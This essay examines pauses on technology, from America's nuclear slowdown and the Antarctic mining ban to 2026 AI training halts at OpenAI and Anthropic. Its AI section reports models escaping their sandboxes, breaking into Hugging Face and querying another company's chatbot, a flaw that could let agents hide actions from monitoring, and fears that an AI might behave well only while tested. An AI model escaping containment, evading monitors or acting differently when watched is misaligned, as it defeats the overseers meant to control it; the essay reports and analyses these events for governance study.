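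In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about 20 per cent. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the United States began building a reactor that eventually went into operation. Meanwhile, the American economy more than tripled in size between 1978 and 2023, under the same constitution.

Still, this was more a slowdown than a halt. Utilities finished many reactors they had begun, and nuclear output tripled between 1980 and 2000, to about 750 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Regulation was also only one cause of the slowdown. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered in the later 1970s, partly because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. Other countries kept building. France came to get about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear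 power, and China has built more than fifty reactors since the 1990s. The participant argues that American rules held back research everywhere, and notes that China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows a design that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. But the world never paused nuclear power, so we can't tell from its history whether a global pause would need a global government.

The recent nuclear revival suggests that even a slowdown lasting decades can be reversed. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, so that its owner could reopen it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed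 its 2003 phase-out law the same month. However, the Vogtle reactors were seven years late and cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. This was partly because American companies had lost reactor-building skills during the slowdown, and lifting restrictions does not bring those skills back.

Barnett also cites the American nuclear industry as an example of rules so strict that they work like a ban. Both sides therefore agree that a technology can stall for decades without anyone voting for a permanent halt, but they disagree about what it would take to keep AI stalled. Coal and gas could replace nuclear power, and a reactor is too large to hide. If advanced AI proved far more profitable than anything that could replace it, and people could copy it between computers, the temptation to break a pause would be much greater. The participant answers that politicians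 hear extravagant promises about every new technology and don't know that these are true. Also, only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so regulators could start with them.

The participant also acknowledges that most of the historical examples last about fifty years. They argue that an institution survives for a thousand years by persuading each new generation that it is worth keeping, which works better than force. This makes a police state less necessary, but it also supports Hanson, because a halt that everyone had learned to admire would need few police.

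### Designing a pause that can end

Many pauses stay in force until people agree to end them. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show why this causes trouble even among people who want nearly the same things. In their basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies while circumstances change. If they disagree, the last policy stays. In the final round, each player votes for the policy it prefers then. In earlier rounds, each player also considers which policy it wants in place when they next disagree, and may vote against its present interests to secure that policy.

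Suppose a cautious group of countries and an eager group must both agree before a pause can start or stop. In an ordinary year, the pause is worth 1 to the cautious group and −1 to the eager one. In one year out of ten, alarming news raises its value to 4 for the cautious group and 2 for the eager one. In another one out of ten, reassuring news lowers its value to −2 and −4, respectively.

If the pause is in force when reassuring news arrives, both groups would gain that year by lifting it. But the cautious know that the eager would not restore it in an ordinary year. On average, four ordinary years pass before the next important news, so the cautious would gain 2 now and lose 4 later, and they refuse to lift it. For the same reason, if no pause is in force, the eager refuse to start one even in an alarming year. The two groups never agree to a change, although they want the same thing in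 one year out of five.

The deadlock in this example appears only if the groups value next year at more than about 83 per cent of this year. Patience makes the problem worse in the general model too, and Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in the published version, conclude that sufficiently patient players can reach complete gridlock however similar their preferences are. This is a problem for the Long Reflection, which requires people to be extraordinarily patient. Requiring a larger majority also worsens gridlock, because more people have to agree and each of them votes more defensively.

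A sunset clause, which ends a measure automatically unless people renew it, removes this motive. If the pause lapses every year, the eager can accept it in an alarming year without risking being stuck with it. Compared with never pausing, a pause with a sunset clause is worth an average of 0.4 a year to the cautious and 0.2 to the eager, while a permanent pause would be worth 1 a year to the cautious and −1 to the eager. Both groups therefore gain if they agree to a sunset clause before any pause begins, but once an open-ended pause is in force, the cautious would lose by adding one.

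In the model, living under a policy never changes what the players want, so it leaves out Hanson's main concern. It also assumes that a year without a pause does no lasting harm. If the danger is irreversible, a sunset clause lets the group that most wants to resume end the pause just by refusing to renew it. Whether a pause should expire or continue by default therefore depends on which mistake people could correct more easily, ending it too early or keeping it too long.

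| Rule for ending the pause | If nobody can agree | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, with consensus needed to lift it | It continues | A small group can keep it forever |
| Fixed date with no renewal | It ends | The work may be unfinished |
| Sunset clause with renewal by vote | It ends | A deadlock ends it early, or renewal becomes routine |
| A finding by a named body | It continues until the finding | The body may never be able to make the finding |
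| Release case by case | It continues for the remaining cases | Officials may approve too much or too little |

An end condition also has to be something people can meet. Suppose a pause will end when a machine has passed enough trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 100 trials a day, this takes a month. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million trials, which takes 82 years. No number of trials can prove that it will never fail. Some people fear that an AI might behave well only while people are testing it. If a machine might do this, the trials would prove little, and the pause would need a different end condition.

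Dai's condition is harder still. One of the human flaws he lists in *The Long (Self-)Correction* is that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. If a pause is to last until they have corrected this, people whose judgement is in doubt will have to decide whether they have succeeded.

Japan set a more practical condition for restarting its reactors after Fukushima. None was running by September 2013, but a new regulator had published safety standards that July, and each reactor could restart once it met them and the local authorities agreed. The first restarted in 2015, and fourteen had done so by the end of 2024. A commenter on Barnett's essay suggests a similar approach for AI, in which experts would release particular kinds of system as they became convinced that those were safe. This avoids a single vote on whether to end the whole pause. It is still slow, since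 most of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident have never run again.

A pause with a sunset clause may also outlast its end date. If each renewal of a two-year pause has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the pause will last 20 years on average. Dziuda and Loeper list several American taxes and tax cuts that had end dates. The surcharge that helped pay for the Vietnam War expired in 1970, but Congress made most of the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 permanent. They also mention Britain's income tax, which Parliament must renew every year. Robert Peel reintroduced it in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since.

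## Selective and repeated pauses as a middle course

A society could pause only the most dangerous technological steps, release each after review, and let everything else change. It would not need a government with powers over ordinary life, and it would never face a single vote on whether to end the entire pause. Toby Ord says he and MacAskill had something like this in mind all along.

### Ord's reply to Hanson

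Ord replied to Hanson in 2026, in the discussion below Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He says Hanson attacks a straw man version of the Long Reflection, one that bans every new technology and choice until it is proved safe or the reflection ends. Ord would delay only radical steps, such as creating superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking) and spreading humanity through the galaxy.

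Each delay could end separately while the reflection continued. Ord would hold back a dangerous technology until people were sure that the risk was low or couldn't be avoided, or until they had worked out a safer version. They would then adopt whatever they judged worthwhile. In the meantime, they could build narrower tools to help them think, and he mentions Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics software Mathematica as models.

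Hanson wrote about irreversible change rather than new technology, so Ord's summary of him is a bit loose. The reply still answers the charge of a general halt, since nobody would have to police where people build their houses or how many children they have.

However, all the ordinary changes in Hanson's argument would then continue, and within a few centuries they would reshape the people doing the reflecting. Ord accepts this and seems to welcome it. He sees the Long Reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality over thousands of years. He would be cautious about giving it a formal structure, because that could make it easier to get stuck. He is confident because moral thinking advanced over the last three thousand years, even though the few people free to do it were often out of touch with one another.

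That record is hard to interpret. People judge past progress by the values they hold now, so almost any long drift that ended in those values would look like progress. One commenter in the same discussion credits technology with much of the improvement, since rich people who have machines and paid servants have less use for slaves. If that is right, moral progress partly depends on the ordinary technological change that a general halt would stop, which favours Ord's narrower version. Another commenter warns that reflection is path dependent, because what people learn first affects how they understand what they learn later. Two equally careful societies might reach different answers, and neither could tell whether an early accident had determined its own.

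Ord's version also needs very long restraint in the areas it covers, because he would ideally give the reflection thousands of years. For a ban to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years, its yearly risk of breakdown must be about one in 28,500, a tenth of the risk allowed for a 300-year ban. A particular ban could end much sooner if people found a safe version of the technology. A worse reason for ending it would be that a rival is about to build the technology anyway. People may then decide that they can't avoid the risk, and on one reading of Ord's second condition they could go ahead themselves.

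### Dai's Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (24 July 2026), Dai argues that lack of time isn't the main obstacle, because more time would achieve little unless people also corrected their own flaws. He lists eight. For instance, every major moral theory has serious problems, and people often use morality to compete for status. They care a lot about power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, but they rarely discuss this when they plan for humanity's future. They are easily misled by flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments. They don't understand philosophy well enough to know how to get better at it, and they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obedient. Dai chose these flaws because they look hard to fix even with help from AI or with more intelligent humans.

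His hope rests on much the same evidence as Ord's. Humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over a very long time, so he would preserve the conditions that allowed it and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

Ord regards the two ideas as parts of the same thing, and sees the flaws Dai lists as ones people would have to fix during the reflection. He acknowledges that he hadn't explicitly thought about many of them when he wrote *The Precipice*. He isn't fully persuaded, and says he is unsure how to define clearly what it means for humans to be bad at philosophy. He also wants people to use the time to learn more science, so that they know what humanity could achieve and the drawbacks of each route. Both men want this to happen before anyone builds superintelligence.

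Ord and Dai disagree about whether security has to come first. Ord would deal with the current dangers and build good defences before starting to reflect. Dai believes humanity can't be secure until the correction is largely finished, because even people who had dealt with every other risk might drift irreversibly towards a bad outcome, or become so confident that they ended the process too early. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them. He also thinks an informal process is less likely to fail because of how it was set up. But he concedes that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification.

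Dai and Ord disagree partly because they use the word "security" differently. Dai counts a permanent wrong turn as a failure of security, while Ord's first stage is mainly about extinction and collapse. The rest of the disagreement depends on how quickly people improve. Imagine a society with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of taking an irreversible wrong turn. If that risk never falls, the chance of avoiding one for 3,000 years is 5 per cent. If it halves every 200 years as people correct their flaws, the chance of avoiding one forever is about 75 per cent. Nobody has measured either rate. But Ord's order of stages works only if something like the second case is true, and half of the danger then comes in the first 200 years, when people are still nearly as flawed as they are now. Dai is therefore right to worry about the early stages even if Ord is right about the later ones.

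Several commenters think Dai has chosen the wrong target. One says the true precondition is large-scale coordination, because people need it both to contain the dangers and to run a Long Self-Correction. Dai mentions coordination but leaves it off his list. Another commenter proposes an easier goal than improving human nature. Societies learn by trial and error, so it may be enough to prevent the few mistakes they could never correct. This would give Ord's list of radical steps a clear principle, but the list might not stay short. The commenter's examples are an AI takeover and the loss of biodiversity, and ordinary farming, fishing and building cause much of that loss.

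### Viatopia

MacAskill now promotes an aim that requires no halt. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, he uses "viatopia" to mean a stage at which society is well on its way to one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares it to high ground, which lost travellers can sensibly head for before they know where they want to go. A viatopia would probably have material abundance, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures open and help better arguments win over time.

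MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it, which he rejects because past utopias look terrible to later generations. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended. He likes much about this approach, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, so people will need some way to decide between them.

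The Long Reflection is one possible viatopia, and MacAskill no longer wants to assume that it has to be long. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the Forethought newsletter version, notes in a footnote that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time. Hanson's objection would then be much weaker, because nobody would have to prevent change for centuries. But people would first have to get through the creation of superintelligence, and Ord and Dai want to postpone that risk.

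Another footnote defines a "best feasible outcome" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, and a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of being guaranteed such an outcome. If the guarantee is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies even though it is far from existential security. MacAskill includes low catastrophic risk among the things a viatopia might need, but the definition doesn't strictly require it.

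The idea of viatopia offers a way to judge pauses but no rule for when to pause. MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and his list contains reasons for both. Nobody can calculate the expected value of a whole society well enough to decide when a pause should end. Viatopia also still involves some lock-in, because he wants its institutions to be stable enough that they are hard to overturn.

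### When selective pauses become a general one

Under Ord's scheme, people would pause each dangerous technology as it appeared and release it after a review. Whether the scheme stays selective depends mainly on how long the reviews take. By Little's law from queueing theory, the average number of technologies on hold equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average length of a review.

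Suppose a new area comes up for review every five years on average, or 0.2 areas a year. If each review takes three years, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 areas are on hold on average. If each takes 100 years, the average is 0.2 × 100 = 20, because every area that came up in the past century is still on hold. The last column of the table assumes that new areas arrive at random.

| Length of each review | Average number on hold | Share of the time with nothing on hold |
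|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.6 | 55% |
| 10 years | 2 | 14% |
| 30 years | 6 | 0.2% |
| 100 years | 20 | Almost none |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often truly dangerous technologies will appear. If one appeared every fifty years, 100-year reviews would leave only two on hold at a time. But a few very long reviews are enough to fill the list. If a new area came up every five years, and nine reviews in ten took three years while the tenth took 1,000, about 20 long pauses would eventually be in force at any time, compared with an average of about half a short one. The long pauses would build up slowly, with two after the first century and four after the second, so the founders of such a system might never see it become oppressive.

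The length of the list is also a poor measure of how much of life it affects. Twenty bans on things like settling other stars would hardly affect anyone, while a single ban on faster computers would affect medicine, warfare, entertainment and most offices. If each of the 20 areas also required limits on two neighbouring fields, 60 areas would be restricted in some way.

Keeping reviews short is the obvious remedy, but hurried reviewers make more mistakes. If one new area came up for review every five years and people eventually approved them all, they would approve about 100 technologies in 500 years. If each approval had a 1 per cent chance of being a fatal error, they would have a 37 per cent chance of making none. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, they could make a fatal error no more than about once in 10,000 approvals. A three-year review could hardly give that much assurance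 about something as new as superintelligence, so the people who take the danger most seriously will keep asking for longer reviews.

Reviewers can also fall behind. If a new case arose every five years and a single panel needed six years for each, the panel would have finished about 16 of 20 cases after a century, and the backlog would keep growing. More panels would solve this, provided there were enough experts who understood each new field and had no stake in it.

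Short repeated pauses can therefore stay separate if dangerous technologies are rare and people can assess them within a few years. If people need to correct deep flaws in their own judgement before they can assess anything, as Dai believes, every review lasts as long as the correction does. The pauses would then merge, although they would still cover only very powerful technologies.

### The Antarctic mining ban

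Countries have already agreed to one narrow restraint with no end date, a ban on mining in Antarctica. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, they first planned to allow mining, and in 1988 they adopted a convention to regulate it, assuming it might be compatible with protecting the environment. Australia refused to sign in May 1989, and France joined it that August. By October 1991 the same group of countries had adopted a protocol that banned mining instead. The protocol took effect in January 1998, and its Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

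The procedure for changing the Antarctic mining ban changes in 2048, but the ban does not expire then, as many people believe. Until that year, lifting it takes the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the countries (currently 29) that govern Antarctica together. Afterwards, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol. *Article 25* of the protocol requires a majority of the parties to adopt any amendment there, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties when the protocol was adopted. Three quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including all of that original group. To lift the ban, the amendment must also come with binding rules for deciding which mining is acceptable.

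Each original state thus has a veto, much like the small group in Hanson's argument that could prolong a halt forever. But if the conference adopts an amendment to lift the ban and it has not taken effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. A lone objector could therefore keep the ban in the treaty without keeping everyone else bound by it. This also makes the ban weaker than it looks, because a large majority that wanted to mine could be free to do so about five years after the vote.

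No country has tried to mine commercially in Antarctica. In *What will happen to Antarctica in 30 years time?*, the political geographer Klaus Dodds (2018) says that China and the United States support the mining ban only because they can meet their energy needs elsewhere. He gives no direct evidence of their motives, but the economics fit his explanation. In *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, William Muntean cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to sell for more than $200 a barrel to make drilling there worthwhile. The highest price ever was about $150, in 2008. Ice up to three miles thick covers over 98 per cent of the land, and a mining company would have to build its own port, airport and hospital. Muntean thinks these natural barriers matter much more than the law.

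The same countries have been less willing to accept rules that might cost them something. In 2005 they agreed on an annex to the protocol that would make those responsible for an environmental emergency liable for it. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) reports that the annex was still not in force twenty years later, because nine countries, including the United States, China and India, had not approved it. Slow legislatures may explain some of the delay but not all of it, since the mining ban came into force after a little more than six years.

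Low cost is probably only part of the explanation. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, some of the claims overlap, and the original 1959 treaty sets the dispute aside. A mining company would need secure rights to a particular piece of land, which would reopen the question of who owns it. Muntean traces American opposition to mining to the Nixon administration, which wanted to prevent discord in the region. The ban therefore helps countries avoid a territorial dispute as well as protect the environment. It may also keep its own cost low, because nobody has much reason to develop equipment for mines that no one is allowed to open.

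The ban has been in force for about 28 years, which is too short to show that it could last for centuries. Even a ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year would have a 75 per cent chance of surviving 28 years. The ban may face harder tests later, as the ice retreats and the ground rises, exposing new land. In *Emergence of Antarctic mineral resources in a warming world*, Lucas, Richards and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 120,000 square kilometres could appear by 2300 if the ice melts quickly, more than five times the roughly 22,000 that they count as ice-free today. Their estimate is about 36,000 in the moderate case and only 149 in the low case. Even with fast melting, just 1,351 square kilometres would appear by 2100, so most of the pressure on the ban would come in the following two centuries.

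If the part of the Antarctic Peninsula exposed in the fast case is as rich in copper as the Andes, it could hold about 25 million tonnes. Lucas and colleagues expect Antarctic minerals to become more economically attractive over the coming centuries, partly because bare land gives companies somewhere to build. The ice is retreating because of emissions from power stations, cars and farms thousands of miles away, which the protocol doesn't restrict. Ordinary irreversible change elsewhere can therefore remove what protects a selective pause.

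Deep-seabed mining is a useful comparison because companies want those minerals now. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes how the United States has moved since April 2025 to speed up permits in its own and international waters. It has proposed lease sales off American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, although the governor of American Samoa called mining premature and officials received more than 60,000 comments against leasing near the Marianas and Guam. The comparison is imperfect because no treaty bans seabed mining as the protocol bans mining in Antarctica, but countries have had decades to agree on such a ban and have not done so.

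Greenland depends on fishing, and in October 2026 its parliament unanimously told the government to draft a ban on seabed mining that would last until at least the end of 2029 and that later parliaments could extend by two years at a time. Investing News Network's *Greenland's Parliament Halts Seabed Mining Until 2029* (2026) reports that members thought the risk to fisheries outweighed the possible revenue. This suggests that people will accept a pause that involves some loss if they can see what they are protecting and can reconsider it soon.

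Settling the galaxy, one of Ord's two examples, is more like mining in Antarctica. Nobody can do it yet, so a country that promised not to would give up nothing for a long time, though the promise would become harder to keep as ships improved. Superintelligence, his other example, is more like seabed mining because, as Forethought notes, many of the world's largest companies are already racing to build it. The Antarctic mining ban has held so far, which is decent evidence that countries could agree to wait before settling other stars, but weak evidence that they could hold back a technology they expect to profit from soon.

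## Pauses on advanced AI, made and proposed

In 2026, two companies briefly held back a technology they expected to profit from. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice stopped training its most capable models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next one. Other people have proposed much longer pauses. The table lists the pauses roughly from shortest to longest.

| Pause | What stops | Length | What ends it | What continues |
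|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training its most capable models with tools | 11 days | The company repairs a security flaw | Products already on sale |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | One stage of training for its latest models | Two weeks | The company strengthens its safeguards | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | The company is satisfied with its safety work | Small-scale research, products |
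| Law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, November 2026 | Using a much more capable model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days per model | The time runs out, unless an agency extends it | Safety research, work with older models |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No stated test | Weaker systems, products |
| Limit proposed by OpenAI's leaders, November 2026 | Progress beyond successive levels of ability | Not stated | Developers show that their safeguards are good enough | Everything below the current level |
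| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Indefinite | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | All other AI |
| Draft international agreement, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Indefinite | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | Existing models, small training runs |

### Two halts at OpenAI

Companies train a large AI model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, engineers set it tasks and reward it for doing them well. Some tasks require it to run programs, so engineers keep it in a sandbox, a part of the computer system that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

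In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Soon afterwards OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company published this account. OpenAI had also stopped research work that could run code or reach the internet, and let each piece resume once it met the new rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

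OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers and monitor its models more closely. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A month later, another model found a gap in its sandbox and used it to send at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The monitoring detected this, and a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training with tools on its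 most capable models until it had fixed the flaw.

This second halt lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, so the halt must have begun on 20 September. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents succeeded several times, and engineers fixed the weaknesses they had used.

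Both halts resembled the grounding of an aircraft: engineers had a fault to repair, and nearly everything else carried on. But outsiders could not inspect the repair. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, three weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

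A company can isolate some computers in two weeks, but that gives legislators and the public almost no time to consider whether it should build the next model, and OpenAI did not ask them to. The September escape suggests that the August pause was too short even for the engineering work.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic delayed its next model without having had an accident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the company moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it wanted higher standards of security and alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. The security work is mainly about protecting the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which a thief could use to run a copy. StanislavKrym's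 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, includes the main passage of the essay.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be about half of a company's three-month lead over its nearest rival, or about a quarter of a six-month American lead over China.

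Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will postpone pretraining again if it isn't satisfied in January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and that Amodei describes his measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

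Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The pause began only after the company had released two new models on 9 November, which it still sells.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would then have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Neither offers inside evidence. A pure publicity exercise is unlikely because moving more than 100 people to other work is expensive, but outsiders can't tell how much the pause will delay the next Claude. Anthropic could recover some of the lost time if better-protected computers or improved methods let it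 train faster in January.

Anthropic's end condition is less definite than OpenAI's in September. Engineers can test whether a model still escapes through a particular gap, but alignment is a matter of degree, and Anthropic alone will decide how much alignment is enough.

### A wait before each new model builds the next

Amodei is most worried about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement and the successor does the same. He thinks current models can't do this but that models may be able to soon. Anthropic has therefore begun to test a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed it is safe to use inside the company.

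He wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give researchers time to examine each model before it could influence the next.

The wait limits how many generations of models can follow one another in a year. If each generation has to wait 14 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26, however fast the machines work. A 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait allows four. The effect is smaller when people still do much of the work. If a company takes 120 days to build each generation and the whole wait is added to that, a 14-day wait cuts the number of generations per year by about 10 per cent, and a 90-day wait by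 about 43 per cent. The loss would be smaller still if, as is likely in practice, the company kept working with its older models during the wait.

Amodei's legal wait would apply only to a much more capable model. A company could make a series of small improvements, each helping with the next and none large enough to trigger the wait. Hanson's argument that small changes add up would apply inside the laboratory. An agency could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had waited, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

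Amodei would also let regulators block training or release when a model passes some level of ability without matching improvements in safety. He suggests no figures for those levels, which an agency would set. This would allow more public decision-making than a company's private delay, though the agency would need staff who understood the models and did not depend on the companies for information.

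### What continued in November

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November, out of 44 since the start of the year. That is about twice their average rate for 2026.

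The companies must have begun work on these models well before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of it. Rivals could respond only in the models they train next, which will not appear for some time.

Investment in AI also continued. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about $93.5 billion of shares when it joined the stock market in November, and sold another $26 billion to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, which is about $53 billion in revenue every six weeks. Companies that have bought chips and built data centres for them have a strong reason to use them, and investors who paid for growth will expect it.

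Some of the safety work made the companies more dependent on AI. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own wherever it can, for security reasons, and that Claude has sped this up. In its August account, OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending the company against other models. If its engineers stop learning how to do this work themselves, OpenAI will find it hard to go back to doing it without AI.

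OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture given in a personal capacity, describes where this might lead. A company's AI systems might come to do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its money better than people can. If human managers only slowed the company down, its owners would have a strong incentive to remove them, and competitors would have to follow or lose business. People could gradually give up control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should. This is much the same process as Hanson's correlated local choices, with Dafoe's competitive pressure added. A halt to training would not stop it, because companies could keep reorganising around the models they already have.

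### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

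The signatories of 2023 had a fuller agenda for their pause than OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2026. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that everyone followed them. Meanwhile, developers would work with politicians on new regulators and on liability for harm. The pause would last six months, about as long as the biologists' 1974 moratorium, which was to end with the Asilomar conference. The signatories had no equivalent to that conference and did not say what should happen if the rules weren't ready after six months.

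No leading laboratory announced that it would pause. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5, so it could perhaps have promised a six-month pause with little disruption to its work. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and announced in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

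Still, AI companies themselves began to propose limits on the pace of AI. Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much more capable frontier systems became each year. It also proposed an international authority to inspect the largest projects, but would have exempted less powerful systems. The developers never reached such an agreement. Calls to slow down revived in 2026, including a July open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used a similar title for his first essay on the subject that September.

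### Limits without an end date

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. The limit would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

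This is a series of possible pauses. When a model reaches a threshold, everything above that threshold stops unless the safeguards are ready. Altman and Brockman set no dates and name no authority to judge the evidence. They say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how it should decide.

They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gave probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛ to the three words that actually came next in a passage. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

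Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute, but the result depends on which text they use. It also captures little of the skill that a model gains through reinforcement learning or by using tools, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold. Perplexity is also an odd way to compare machines with people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted the next piece of text worse than even fairly small models did, so by that measure AI passed people years ago. OpenAI says that it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and it would have to rely heavily on those.

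The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is simpler and stricter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

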